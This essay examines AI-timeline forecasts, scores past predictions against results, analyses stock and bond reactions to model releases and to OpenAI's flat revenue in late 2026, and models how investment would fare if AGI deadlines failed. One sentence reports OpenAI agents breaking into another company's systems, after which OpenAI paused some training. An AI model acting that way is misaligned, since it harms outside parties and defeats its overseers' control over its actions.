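In November OpenAI released more measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). At OpenAI, at least, AI was not yet doing most of what software engineers do, although Amodei had said it might be by then.

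OpenAI met its target as worded in September. Its agents do a lot of real research work with a supervisor who steps in, but they often fail to finish a morning's work alone. Investors who expected more independent agents might still be disappointed, as DARPA reportedly was in the 1970s with a speech program that met nearly all of its written targets.

The automated researcher due in March 2028 could cause the same argument, because AI Productivity calls it "fully autonomous" while OpenAI's September declaration describes a system that works "under human supervision". OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. In the summer of 2026, it paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on the same weekend OpenAI declared the intern finished,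 Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

### Todd's scores

Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, later checked how 18 months of forecasts had turned out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, Todd himself and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Many of the numbers come from surveys and from a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. He checked them against test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work:

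| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
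| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about the two tests but still guessed far too low. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to guess too high, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

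Even OpenAI was too cautious about mathematics. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), the company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million reward, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

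Todd thinks he guessed low partly because he didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He also misjudged what small gains on a test meant. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, the next similar step may take it to 8% rather than 6%, so a forecaster who keeps adding two points will soon guess far too low.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over and speeds up AI research, was also fairly accurate. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Todd later estimated 70% to 90%. At 70%, a development that the scenario placed 24 months away would take about 34 months.

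### How far the scores can be trusted

Todd's rule of thumb comes from short forecasts, and it is unclear how to apply it to long ones. The leaders might always be up to twelve months late, or they might take up to three times as long as they say. For a six-month forecast, both come to 18 months. For a longer one, they can be years apart:

| Claim | Stated deadline | If twelve months late | If it takes three times as long |
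|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of a software engineer's work | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | December 2027 | December 2028 | August 2030 |
| OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | March 2029 | January 2033 |

Eighteen months of data cannot show which of these is right, so "slightly too optimistic" could mean that OpenAI's automated researcher arrives one year or almost five years late.

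Accurate forecasts of test scores are also weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, but they predicted the test scores no better than those who expected a longer wait. Some people with late dates for AGI expect scores to rise just as quickly but think the scores matter less.

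*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests that test scores overstate how much real work AI can do reliably. It compares the length of task that AI should complete 80% of the time, as estimated from test scores, with the length OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. For the same models, the test-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents could complete real tasks of only about 12 minutes 80% of the time.

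Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from other test scores, and some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap this large is hard to dismiss. Test designers choose tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is full of vague instructions and unfamiliar code. Several of the results Todd scored come from tests of this kind, though revenue and the solved maths problems do not.

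### Marcus's case against the forecasters

Marcus's main example is Musk. In April 2024 Musk's deadline was 20 months away, and in August 2026 his new one was 16 months away, so the wait had shortened by only four months in 28 months. Marcus accuses Musk of quietly moving the date from 2025 to 2027. That is a little unfair, because the new prediction excludes physical work and arguably sets a higher standard for everything else.

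Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million against each prediction and got no reply. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the first bet to $10 million. Marcus also blames journalists for repeating such claims without checking the speaker's record, as they did for years with Musk's promises about driverless cars.

In late 2024 Marcus proposed ten challenges for AI, some that ordinary people could meet and others that only exceptional people could. He predicted that no single system would meet more than four by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as correct. In early September 2026 he said "approximately zero" had been solved. But he was badly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that came the next year, and Marcus called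 the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Marcus and Todd disagree partly because they judge late predictions differently. If something promised in one year arrives in two, Marcus can call the prediction failed and Todd can call it nearly right. AI Forecast Ledger, like Marcus, goes by the deadline. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Ledger is meant to record the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

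The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is even more selective. It sorts forecasts into "falsified" and "open", with no category for those that came true. It also includes the three-to-eight-year forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky, who denied making it.

Both ways of counting matter to someone deciding whether to fund a company. A company that needs new money every year may not survive a one-year delay, though the delay may make little difference to a rich investor.

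### Right about the technology, wrong about the economy

In 2026 Altman called the industry's technical predictions "roughly right" and its social and economic ones "pretty wrong". *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a May interview in which Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He was "delighted" to have been wrong, but added that those job losses might still happen.

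Altman went further in August, telling the podcaster David Senra that he had expected GPT-4, released in 2023, to disrupt businesses quickly, but that "the economy just has so much inertia". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman admits it’s going to take a long time* quotes him as saying that people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He admitted that he still answers his own email, but The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* points out that he didn't name any OpenAI forecast that he now thought was wrong.

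Altman was talking about how fast people would change their habits, and he became more optimistic about the technology at about the same time. Altman said in an interview published around 1 September, and quoted by Marcus, that a year earlier he had not expected superintelligence in the short term, but "Now I think it may happen".

Amodei's position on jobs has also changed. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A year later he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. An office of ten people working this way would still need all ten if its customers wanted ten times as much work, but only three if they wanted three times as much. Amodei's new argument depends on demand growing about as fast as productivity. His earlier forecast runs until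 2030, so it could still come true.

The evidence so far mostly supports the calmer view. Rogelberg cites Yale Budget Lab research that has found no significant change since 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people in the jobs most exposed to AI stay unemployed. Technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by late May 2026, close to the total for all of 2025, and some blamed AI. But companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Todd also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

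The labs' revenue is the one economic measure that grew faster than people predicted. Forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Productivity has hardly moved despite this growth. Even $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, so the labs can become very large businesses long before their effects show up in national statistics.

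### Compared with the 1960s

Progress is much easier to measure now than when Herbert Simon and Minsky predicted human-level machines. Their sponsors had a few small programs to look at and no agreed way to judge progress. A funder today can compare each model with the last one on hundreds of tests, or simply use it. But the measurements are less reliable for the most capable models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) discusses a model estimated to complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time. There were so few long tasks to test it on that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

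Definitions are about as loose as they were when Minsky said the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Today's leaders use "AGI", "powerful AI", "superintelligence" and "smarter than any one human" for overlapping ideas. OpenAI now talks a lot about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) joked that "it's their new AGI". A company that changes its goal before the old date arrives may never visibly miss a prediction. Misses are easier to see with narrow goals such as the research intern, even when the company writes the definition itself.

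Today's lab leaders have much more money at stake than Simon and Minsky, who were professors whose laboratories needed grants. Marcus thinks Musk's forecasts help the share prices of his companies, and Rogelberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in May to go public at estimated valuations of $1 trillion each. A reader commenting on Todd's March 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, thought company heads were "outrageously motivated" to give the shortest timelines they could.

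The leaders' commercial interests are a good reason to discount what they say, but don't show that they are wrong. The superforecasters had no companies to promote and did worse. The leaders' interests also don't all favour bold claims. Predictions of mass unemployment are bad publicity for a company about to sell shares, and Rogelberg links the softer tone on jobs to planned share sales. Pachocki's call for a slowdown would be unlikely to attract investors unless they took it as a sign of how powerful the technology had become.

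The frontier labs have many paying customers, whereas Simon's and Minsky's laboratories had almost none to fall back on when ARPA's priorities changed. A company that pays OpenAI for coding help can see within weeks whether it is worth the price, and has no particular reason to care whether an automated researcher arrives in 2028 or 2033.

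## How investors reacted to disappointments in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 many users disliked OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, and in December 2026 newspapers reported that the company's revenue had stopped growing. AI shares fell sharply soon after each piece of news. Both episodes are small tests of whether bad news from a leading AI company can make investors withdraw money, though neither involved a missed date for AGI.

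### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman had compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Many users cared more about its manner, which they found colder than its predecessor GPT-4o's. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. According to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025), one trader made $10,000 in a few hours by betting that Google's Gemini would beat GPT-5 in a popularity contest.

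At a dinner with reporters the next week, Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout". He said investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", but also thought AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He told the reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and said it already had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them.

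Investors did not sell when users complained about GPT-5, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index closed at a record high on 13 August. On 19 August, twelve days after GPT-5's release, Nvidia fell about 3.5%, the software company Palantir about 9% and the Nasdaq about 1.5%. Altman's remark about overexcited investors and the publicity for a report from MIT researchers that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots had produced no measurable return were both more recent than the release. Investors were also waiting for a speech on interest rates by the head of the Federal Reserve. GPT-5 may have added to their doubts, but the timing suggests that it wasn't the main cause of the falls.

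The doubts did not last. In early September 2025 investors put $13 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $183 billion, and at the end of October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Over the following year Alphabet more than doubled its quarterly capital spending, and in November 2026 Anthropic went public. Its initial public offering raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and was the largest ever, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

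Investors could easily forgive the disappointment of GPT-5 because Altman's comparison of the model to an expert was too vague to check, and OpenAI could fix the most common complaint by bringing back the old model.

### The sell-off of 4 December 2026

Late on 3 December 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI calculates the figure by adding its subscription sales to a yearly projection of recent usage.

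If $50 billion was 20% below OpenAI's target, the target was $62.5 billion. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) instead reports that OpenAI had expected nearly 20% more than it got, which puts the target just under $60 billion. Either target allowed for slower growth. Revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, by Landymore's account, and OpenAI needed only another 20% to 25% to reach the target. With a month of the quarter left, it had achieved almost none of that growth.

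The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" some things about it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was very impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. OpenAI also faced new models from Google and Amazon. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing", that its advertising business was expanding fast, and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

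OpenAI is private, so investors who were worried about it had to sell shares in other companies. The table gives closing figures from Deutscher and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and a report on Tokyo trading from The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026):

| Company or index | Change on 4 December | What it does |
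|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Up 15% early on, down 7% at the close | Early investor in OpenAI |
| CoreWeave | Down 12% | Rents computing power to OpenAI and others |
| Nebius and Iren | Down 11% each | Compete with CoreWeave |
| AMD and Broadcom | Down about 8% each | Make AI chips |
| Nvidia | Down 7.8% | Makes most of the leading AI chips |
| Nasdaq | Down 2.4% | Index with many technology companies |
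| S&P 500 | Down 1.5% | Index of large American companies |
| Anthropic | Up 4% | OpenAI's main rival |

Anthropic's shares were roughly flat in mid-afternoon, 45% above their $83 offering price according to Forlini, and rose before the close. If investors had decided that AI in general was a bad investment, Anthropic's shares should have fallen with the rest. Deutscher suggests investors may have seen OpenAI's difficulties as good for Anthropic.

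The contrast is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The previous day, Inquisitr had reported that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index and that funds were expected to buy roughly $6 billion of its shares as a result (story linked in Inquisitr, 2026, *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*). Those purchases would support the price whatever investors thought of OpenAI. The 45% gain was also very recent. The shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first day, 19 November (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but five days later they were trading below the offering price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

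### Other reasons to sell

Nvidia had serious problems of its own. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions about how its chips had reached China. The next day the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. Deutscher and Xinhua both link the fall in Nvidia's shares to Semafor's report.

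Nvidia missed the SEC deadline for its quarterly report and blamed weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Combs (2026) adds in *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* that Huang's testimony contributed to the delay. A late filing would worry shareholders even if OpenAI were beating all its targets.

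AI shares had also been falling for weeks. On 20 November, Nvidia dropped about 14% and AMD about 13%, according to *Anthropic’s $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026). Reuters reported that day that the SEC was looking into possible accounting issues at Nvidia, almost two weeks before the *Journal*'s story about OpenAI. By 4 December, Nvidia had lost 27% in a month, according to *OpenAI收入零增长 AI股回调 英伟达跌超7%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Its large fall that Friday was only about half the size of the one on 20 November.

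Two other details suggest that the OpenAI story still mattered. After Huang's hearing had ended and before the New York market opened, SoftBank's shares went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in Tokyo, a fall of about 19% from their high for the day. AMD and Broadcom, which had both agreed to supply chips to OpenAI, fell about as much as Nvidia. Neither had missed a filing deadline, and trouble at Nvidia might normally have helped them. But Nvidia's accounting problems could also have made investors doubt the strength of demand for AI chips, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

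CoreWeave's 12% fall is weaker evidence about OpenAI than it seems, because CoreWeave's competitors fell almost as much. If investors had worried only about OpenAI paying its bills, the companies that depended on it most should have fallen much further than the others. Investors seem to have sold shares across the whole business of renting out AI computers.

Interest rates don't explain the sell-off. A weak jobs report that morning lowered the yield on ten-year government bonds from 5.07% to 5.01%, which would usually help technology shares. The Korea Times reported early that afternoon that most American shares were rising while AI companies pulled down the indexes.

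Some of the anxiety may have come from AI being too capable. Russ Mould of the investment firm AJ Bell, quoted in Inquisitr, thought that warnings that week to upgrade encryption quickly had "unsettled markets" before the revenue story made things worse. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

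Nothing in the OpenAI story suggested that AI progress had stalled. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for first place on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's customers weren't spending more, even though it had a top-ranked model.

OpenAI had missed an economic target that it had never made public, so investors learned of the target and the shortfall at the same time, from a newspaper. Mould said the market feared that enormous spending was "not in line with the returns it can currently generate". Someone could share that concern about returns and still expect AGI by 2030.

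### What happens when labs release new models

Averaging over many similar events can reduce the problem of competing causes, because the other news around each event should roughly cancel out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to American government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, including the release of GPT-5.

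Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds because the government pays the same amount whether or not AI companies make a profit. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so yields fall when investors bid prices up. In standard theory, people who expect AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone have less reason to save, so they buy fewer bonds and yields rise. Those who are merely less certain about the future save more, which pushes yields down.

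The method works like this:

1. Record how much each yield changed on every trading day.
2. Label each day by its distance from nearby releases. A day might be 3 trading days after one release and 12 before another.
3. Estimate a typical change for each distance. The model explains that day's change as α₃ + α₋₁₂ plus random noise, where α₃ is the typical change 3 days after a release and α₋₁₂ the typical change 12 days before one.
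4. Add up the typical changes from the start of the window, 15 or 30 trading days before a release, to the same number of days after it.
5. Repeat the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years, to see how often chance alone produces an equally large result.

Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%. Most of the movement began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

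Andrews and Farboodi then separated encouraging releases from disappointing ones, using the forecasting site Metaculus. If the site's median date for general AI moved earlier around a release, they counted it as good news about progress, and if the date moved later, as bad news. The table gives the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme by chance if releases had no effect on yields, after a correction for testing many bonds at once:

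| Releases | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 followed by earlier forecasts | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 followed by later forecasts | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Government bonds moved after good news but hardly reacted to bad news. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 showed no consistent response to either. The one sign of caution was that companies in general had to pay more interest relative to the government after disappointing releases. This is the closest the study comes to showing that investors made money harder to raise, but these were ordinary corporate bonds, and Andrews and Farboodi also looked at many other kinds of prices.

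The 13 releases counted as bad news in the study were also fairly mild disappointments. On other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, forecasters became more optimistic on average even around those releases. The study therefore provides little evidence of how investors would react to a plain failure.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives good reason to be careful with these results. He expanded the sample to 47 releases by including more "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the 24 closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later.

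Open and closed models use similar technology, so Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from AI or how it will spread. He also allows that labs may have happened to release the two kinds of model when yields were moving for other reasons. The jobs report of 4 December 2026, for example, moved the ten-year yield by 0.06 points in a morning, more than half the effect that both studies were trying to detect over several weeks.

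Economists also disagree about what falling yields mean. In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release would have lowered investors' forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, a surprising response to good news about a useful technology. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (thetwocents), written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, disputes that reading. One alternative is that investors would buy more bonds because they had become more optimistic, since AI could raise tax revenue and so make government debt safer.

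Comparing companies' share prices with one another gives a clearer result. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. The economists measured how closely each company's share price followed growth in AI use, then looked at 29 releases from frontier labs and 36 from other developers.

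Over the five days around a frontier release, shares in the companies most exposed to AI use beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%. When Borri and colleagues allowed for other common influences on share prices, the gap shrank to 0.9% and became less certain statistically. Releases from other developers had a smaller effect. They also cite an earlier study of ChatGPT's launch, in which companies whose work was most exposed to AI gained about 5% relative to the least exposed.

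New models therefore seem to change which companies investors prefer more than they change the market's total value. That fits what happened on 4 December, when investors sold OpenAI's partners and bought Anthropic.

### When money moves without leaving

If investors moved their money from OpenAI to Anthropic, that would not be a funding collapse, because the money would still pay for frontier AI. Signs of such a shift appeared before the sell-off. On 1 December the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round. The company had lowered its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Deutscher, and was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had first wanted. Anthropic had raised about four times as much from the public weeks earlier.

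Share prices can show investors' alarm within hours, but funding takes much longer to fall because companies keep spending money they have already raised and new rounds take months. The American government mostly stopped funding machine translation seven years after the latest date Leon Dostert had given for a working system. Ford closed Argo about a year after its deadline for driverless cars, and GM kept paying for Cruise for five years after missing its own. In August 2025, the worst day for AI shares came two weeks before Anthropic announced one of its largest funding rounds up to that point. It will take at least several months of funding rounds and spending reports to tell whether December 2026 was different.

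## What would happen to investment if the AGI timelines visibly failed

OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that month passes without one, investors will have to work out what went wrong, and their answer will probably matter more than the missed date. Three different failures could look much the same at first:

- The deadlines slip, but AI models keep improving.
- The models stop improving in ways that customers will pay for.
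- The models become as capable as promised, but the companies selling them don't earn enough.

Investors buy shares in AI labs such as OpenAI. The labs rent computing power from cloud companies, which buy chips from Nvidia and its competitors. Many of the companies building data centres borrow to pay for them. The kind of failure would determine where in this chain the money stopped first.

### How long OpenAI's money would last

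OpenAI would be in more danger than most labs because it spends far more than it earns. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, meaning that it will pay out that much more cash than it takes in, and another $40 billion in 2027. In February OpenAI had forecast $25 billion for 2026, and it burned only $8 billion in 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Dividing that by the burn gives a rough idea of how long it could go without new money:

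| If OpenAI burns | $130 billion lasts |
|---|---|
| $45 billion a year, as in 2026 | 2.9 years |
| $90 billion a year, twice as much | 1.4 years |
| $40 billion in 2027, then about $64 billion a year | 2.4 years |

The last row comes from OpenAI's own forecasts. In a July presentation, the company expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Subtracting the latest figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030. On this path, OpenAI would run out of money in about May 2029 and need another $103 billion to reach the end of 2030. The true position could be worse, since some of the $130 billion may not be cash and the five-year total may have risen since July along with this year's spending.

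OpenAI's cash burn could double even if it spent no more than planned. Its forecast for 2027 depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion to $105 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). If revenue were only $50 billion, roughly the annualized rate in November, and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $95 billion. Some costs should fall, because serving fewer customers takes less computing power, but only if OpenAI can get out of paying for computers it has already ordered.

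OpenAI has contracts to buy $750 billion of computing capacity through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). That is almost six times the money on its balance sheet. Stan reports a higher figure from the July presentation, $856 billion for computing and infrastructure. In February OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion, though the two totals may not count the same things.

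If OpenAI spent $856 billion on computing and burned $278 billion in cash, customers and partners would have to cover the other $578 billion, along with salaries and every other cost. Partners are paying for much of the construction, which is why the planned burn fell between May and July while the planned spending rose. A partner that lost confidence could therefore hurt OpenAI as badly as a shareholder who did.

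A missed AGI deadline could threaten OpenAI's survival but barely affect Anthropic. Dina reports that OpenAI has given investors more time to join the $20 billion funding round it was struggling to complete, and that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the latest quarter, compared with OpenAI's $13.5 billion. At that rate, the $81 billion Anthropic reportedly raised from the public in November would cover its operating losses for about 35 years, although it also plans to borrow to pay for growth.

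### What a lower chance of AGI does to a lab's value

A simple way to value a lab is to average what it would be worth with AGI and without it:

V = p × A + (1 − p) × B

Suppose a lab would be worth $3 trillion if it built AGI and $0.5 trillion as an ordinary software company if it didn't, and investors put the chance of AGI at 30%. The lab is then worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or $1.25 trillion. If a failed timeline convinces investors that the chance is only 10%, the value drops to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5, or $0.75 trillion. That is a 40% fall, although the lab's customers, staff and products have not changed.

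The three failures affect different parts of the formula. For a delay, the table assumes that investors want a return of 15% a year, so $3 trillion arriving one year later is worth only $2.61 trillion to them now:

| What investors conclude | Change | Value | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will be one year late | A falls to $2.61 trillion | $1.13 trillion | 9% |
| AGI will be three years late | A falls to $1.97 trillion | $0.94 trillion | 25% |
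| Progress has stalled | p falls to 0.1 | $0.75 trillion | 40% |
| Customers will pay half as much, with or without AGI | A and B both halve | $0.63 trillion | 50% |

These are invented numbers, and the ranking would change with others. A ten-year delay would do more damage than the stall in the table.

You can't tell from a lab's share price what its investors believe about AGI. Someone who thought that p was 0.1 and that the lab would be worth $1.06 trillion without AGI would also value it at $1.25 trillion. If that investor gave up on AGI completely, their valuation would fall by only about 16%. How badly a failure would hurt the labs therefore depends largely on how much their present business is worth.

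OpenAI could also keep operating at a lower valuation by selling more of itself. To raise the extra $103 billion, it would have to sell about 8% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about 14% at $0.75 trillion. Existing shareholders would hate the dilution. OpenAI would be in much more trouble if investors refused to buy at any price until they knew where the valuation would settle.

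### If the deadlines slip

Funders have often kept paying for years after a promised date has passed, as GM did with driverless cars. A missed AGI date would probably do limited damage to investment too if each new model were clearly better than the last.

The investors in a lab's next funding round would react first, by offering a lower price or waiting. A lab with two or three years of money could wait too, but one that needed cash within months would have to ask its cloud suppliers to deliver computers later than agreed. The suppliers might not mind much, because other customers would want the capacity if models were still improving. Chipmakers would lose some of the growth their shareholders expected, but lenders would lose very little as long as data centres stayed full.

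If only one lab missed its date, much of the money would probably move to a competitor, much as investors sold OpenAI's partners and bought Anthropic on 4 December 2026.

A long delay is harder to absorb. On Big Technology Podcast, David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, discussed the risk that investments and timelines won't match. Loans come due on fixed dates, and chips lose value every year whether or not AGI has arrived. If a lab bought computers in 2027 expecting AGI in 2028, but AGI didn't arrive until 2033, the lab would need to replace many of them before then.

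Investors might also never agree that a date had been missed. Sequoia Capital has published an essay called "2026: This is AGI" by two of Cahn's colleagues, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang. A struggling lab could adopt a similarly generous definition and declare success. That might help it with shareholders for a while, but it would still have to make its payments to lenders.

### If the models stop improving

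Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". Many of the people investing trillions expect AI to keep advancing at about its current pace, so a long halt could cause a financial crash, he says in Milmo's *‘We could hit a wall’*. Bengio considers a halt unlikely and expects progress to continue. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, is more worried that companies are putting their money into making one kind of model larger. He says they are trying to reach the Moon "by building taller ladders" if AGI needs a different approach.

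If AGI timelines visibly failed, the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft) would probably cut spending first. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that companies would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres by 2028 and that the hyperscalers' own cash would cover half of it. A company that buys chips out of its profits can cut its orders before any funding round fails. If larger models no longer brought in more customers, the hyperscalers would have little reason to build the computers to train them, and Nvidia would lose chip orders within a few quarters.

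The labs would suffer next. They can charge high prices partly because their models are better than the free or cheap ones. If the best models stopped improving, the cheap ones would catch up, and the labs would have to lower their prices just as investors were cutting their estimates of p. The labs could save a lot by training fewer models, so their money might last longer than we would expect from the burn figures. But OpenAI would still have hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts for computers it no longer needed. If it couldn't pay, the losses would pass to its suppliers and then to their lenders.

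Investors would take some time to recognise a stall. One poor model proves little, as the rapid progress after GPT-5 showed, so they might need to see a year or more of disappointing releases. They couldn't rely on test scores either, since OpenAI's revenue was flat in November even though GPT-6.2 ranked highly.

There is currently no sign of a general halt in AI progress. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, AI capabilities have continued to grow since July, especially those of agents and open-weight models.

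### If AGI arrives but the revenue doesn't

A machine that could do most intellectual work would be very useful, but its maker might earn little from it. If five labs sold equally capable systems, competition could push the price close to the cost of running the computers. *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank warned in November that cheaper models could undermine the earnings investors expect.

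Profits from AI could also come too late. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, listed late profits and weaker public trust among the risks of AI investment. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), thinks people usually expect too much from a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. According to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, she worries that people will give up on AI if it doesn't raise productivity straight away.

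Lenders would react much earlier to missing revenue than to a missed AGI date, because a loan depends on the borrower's income. The withdrawal might go like this:

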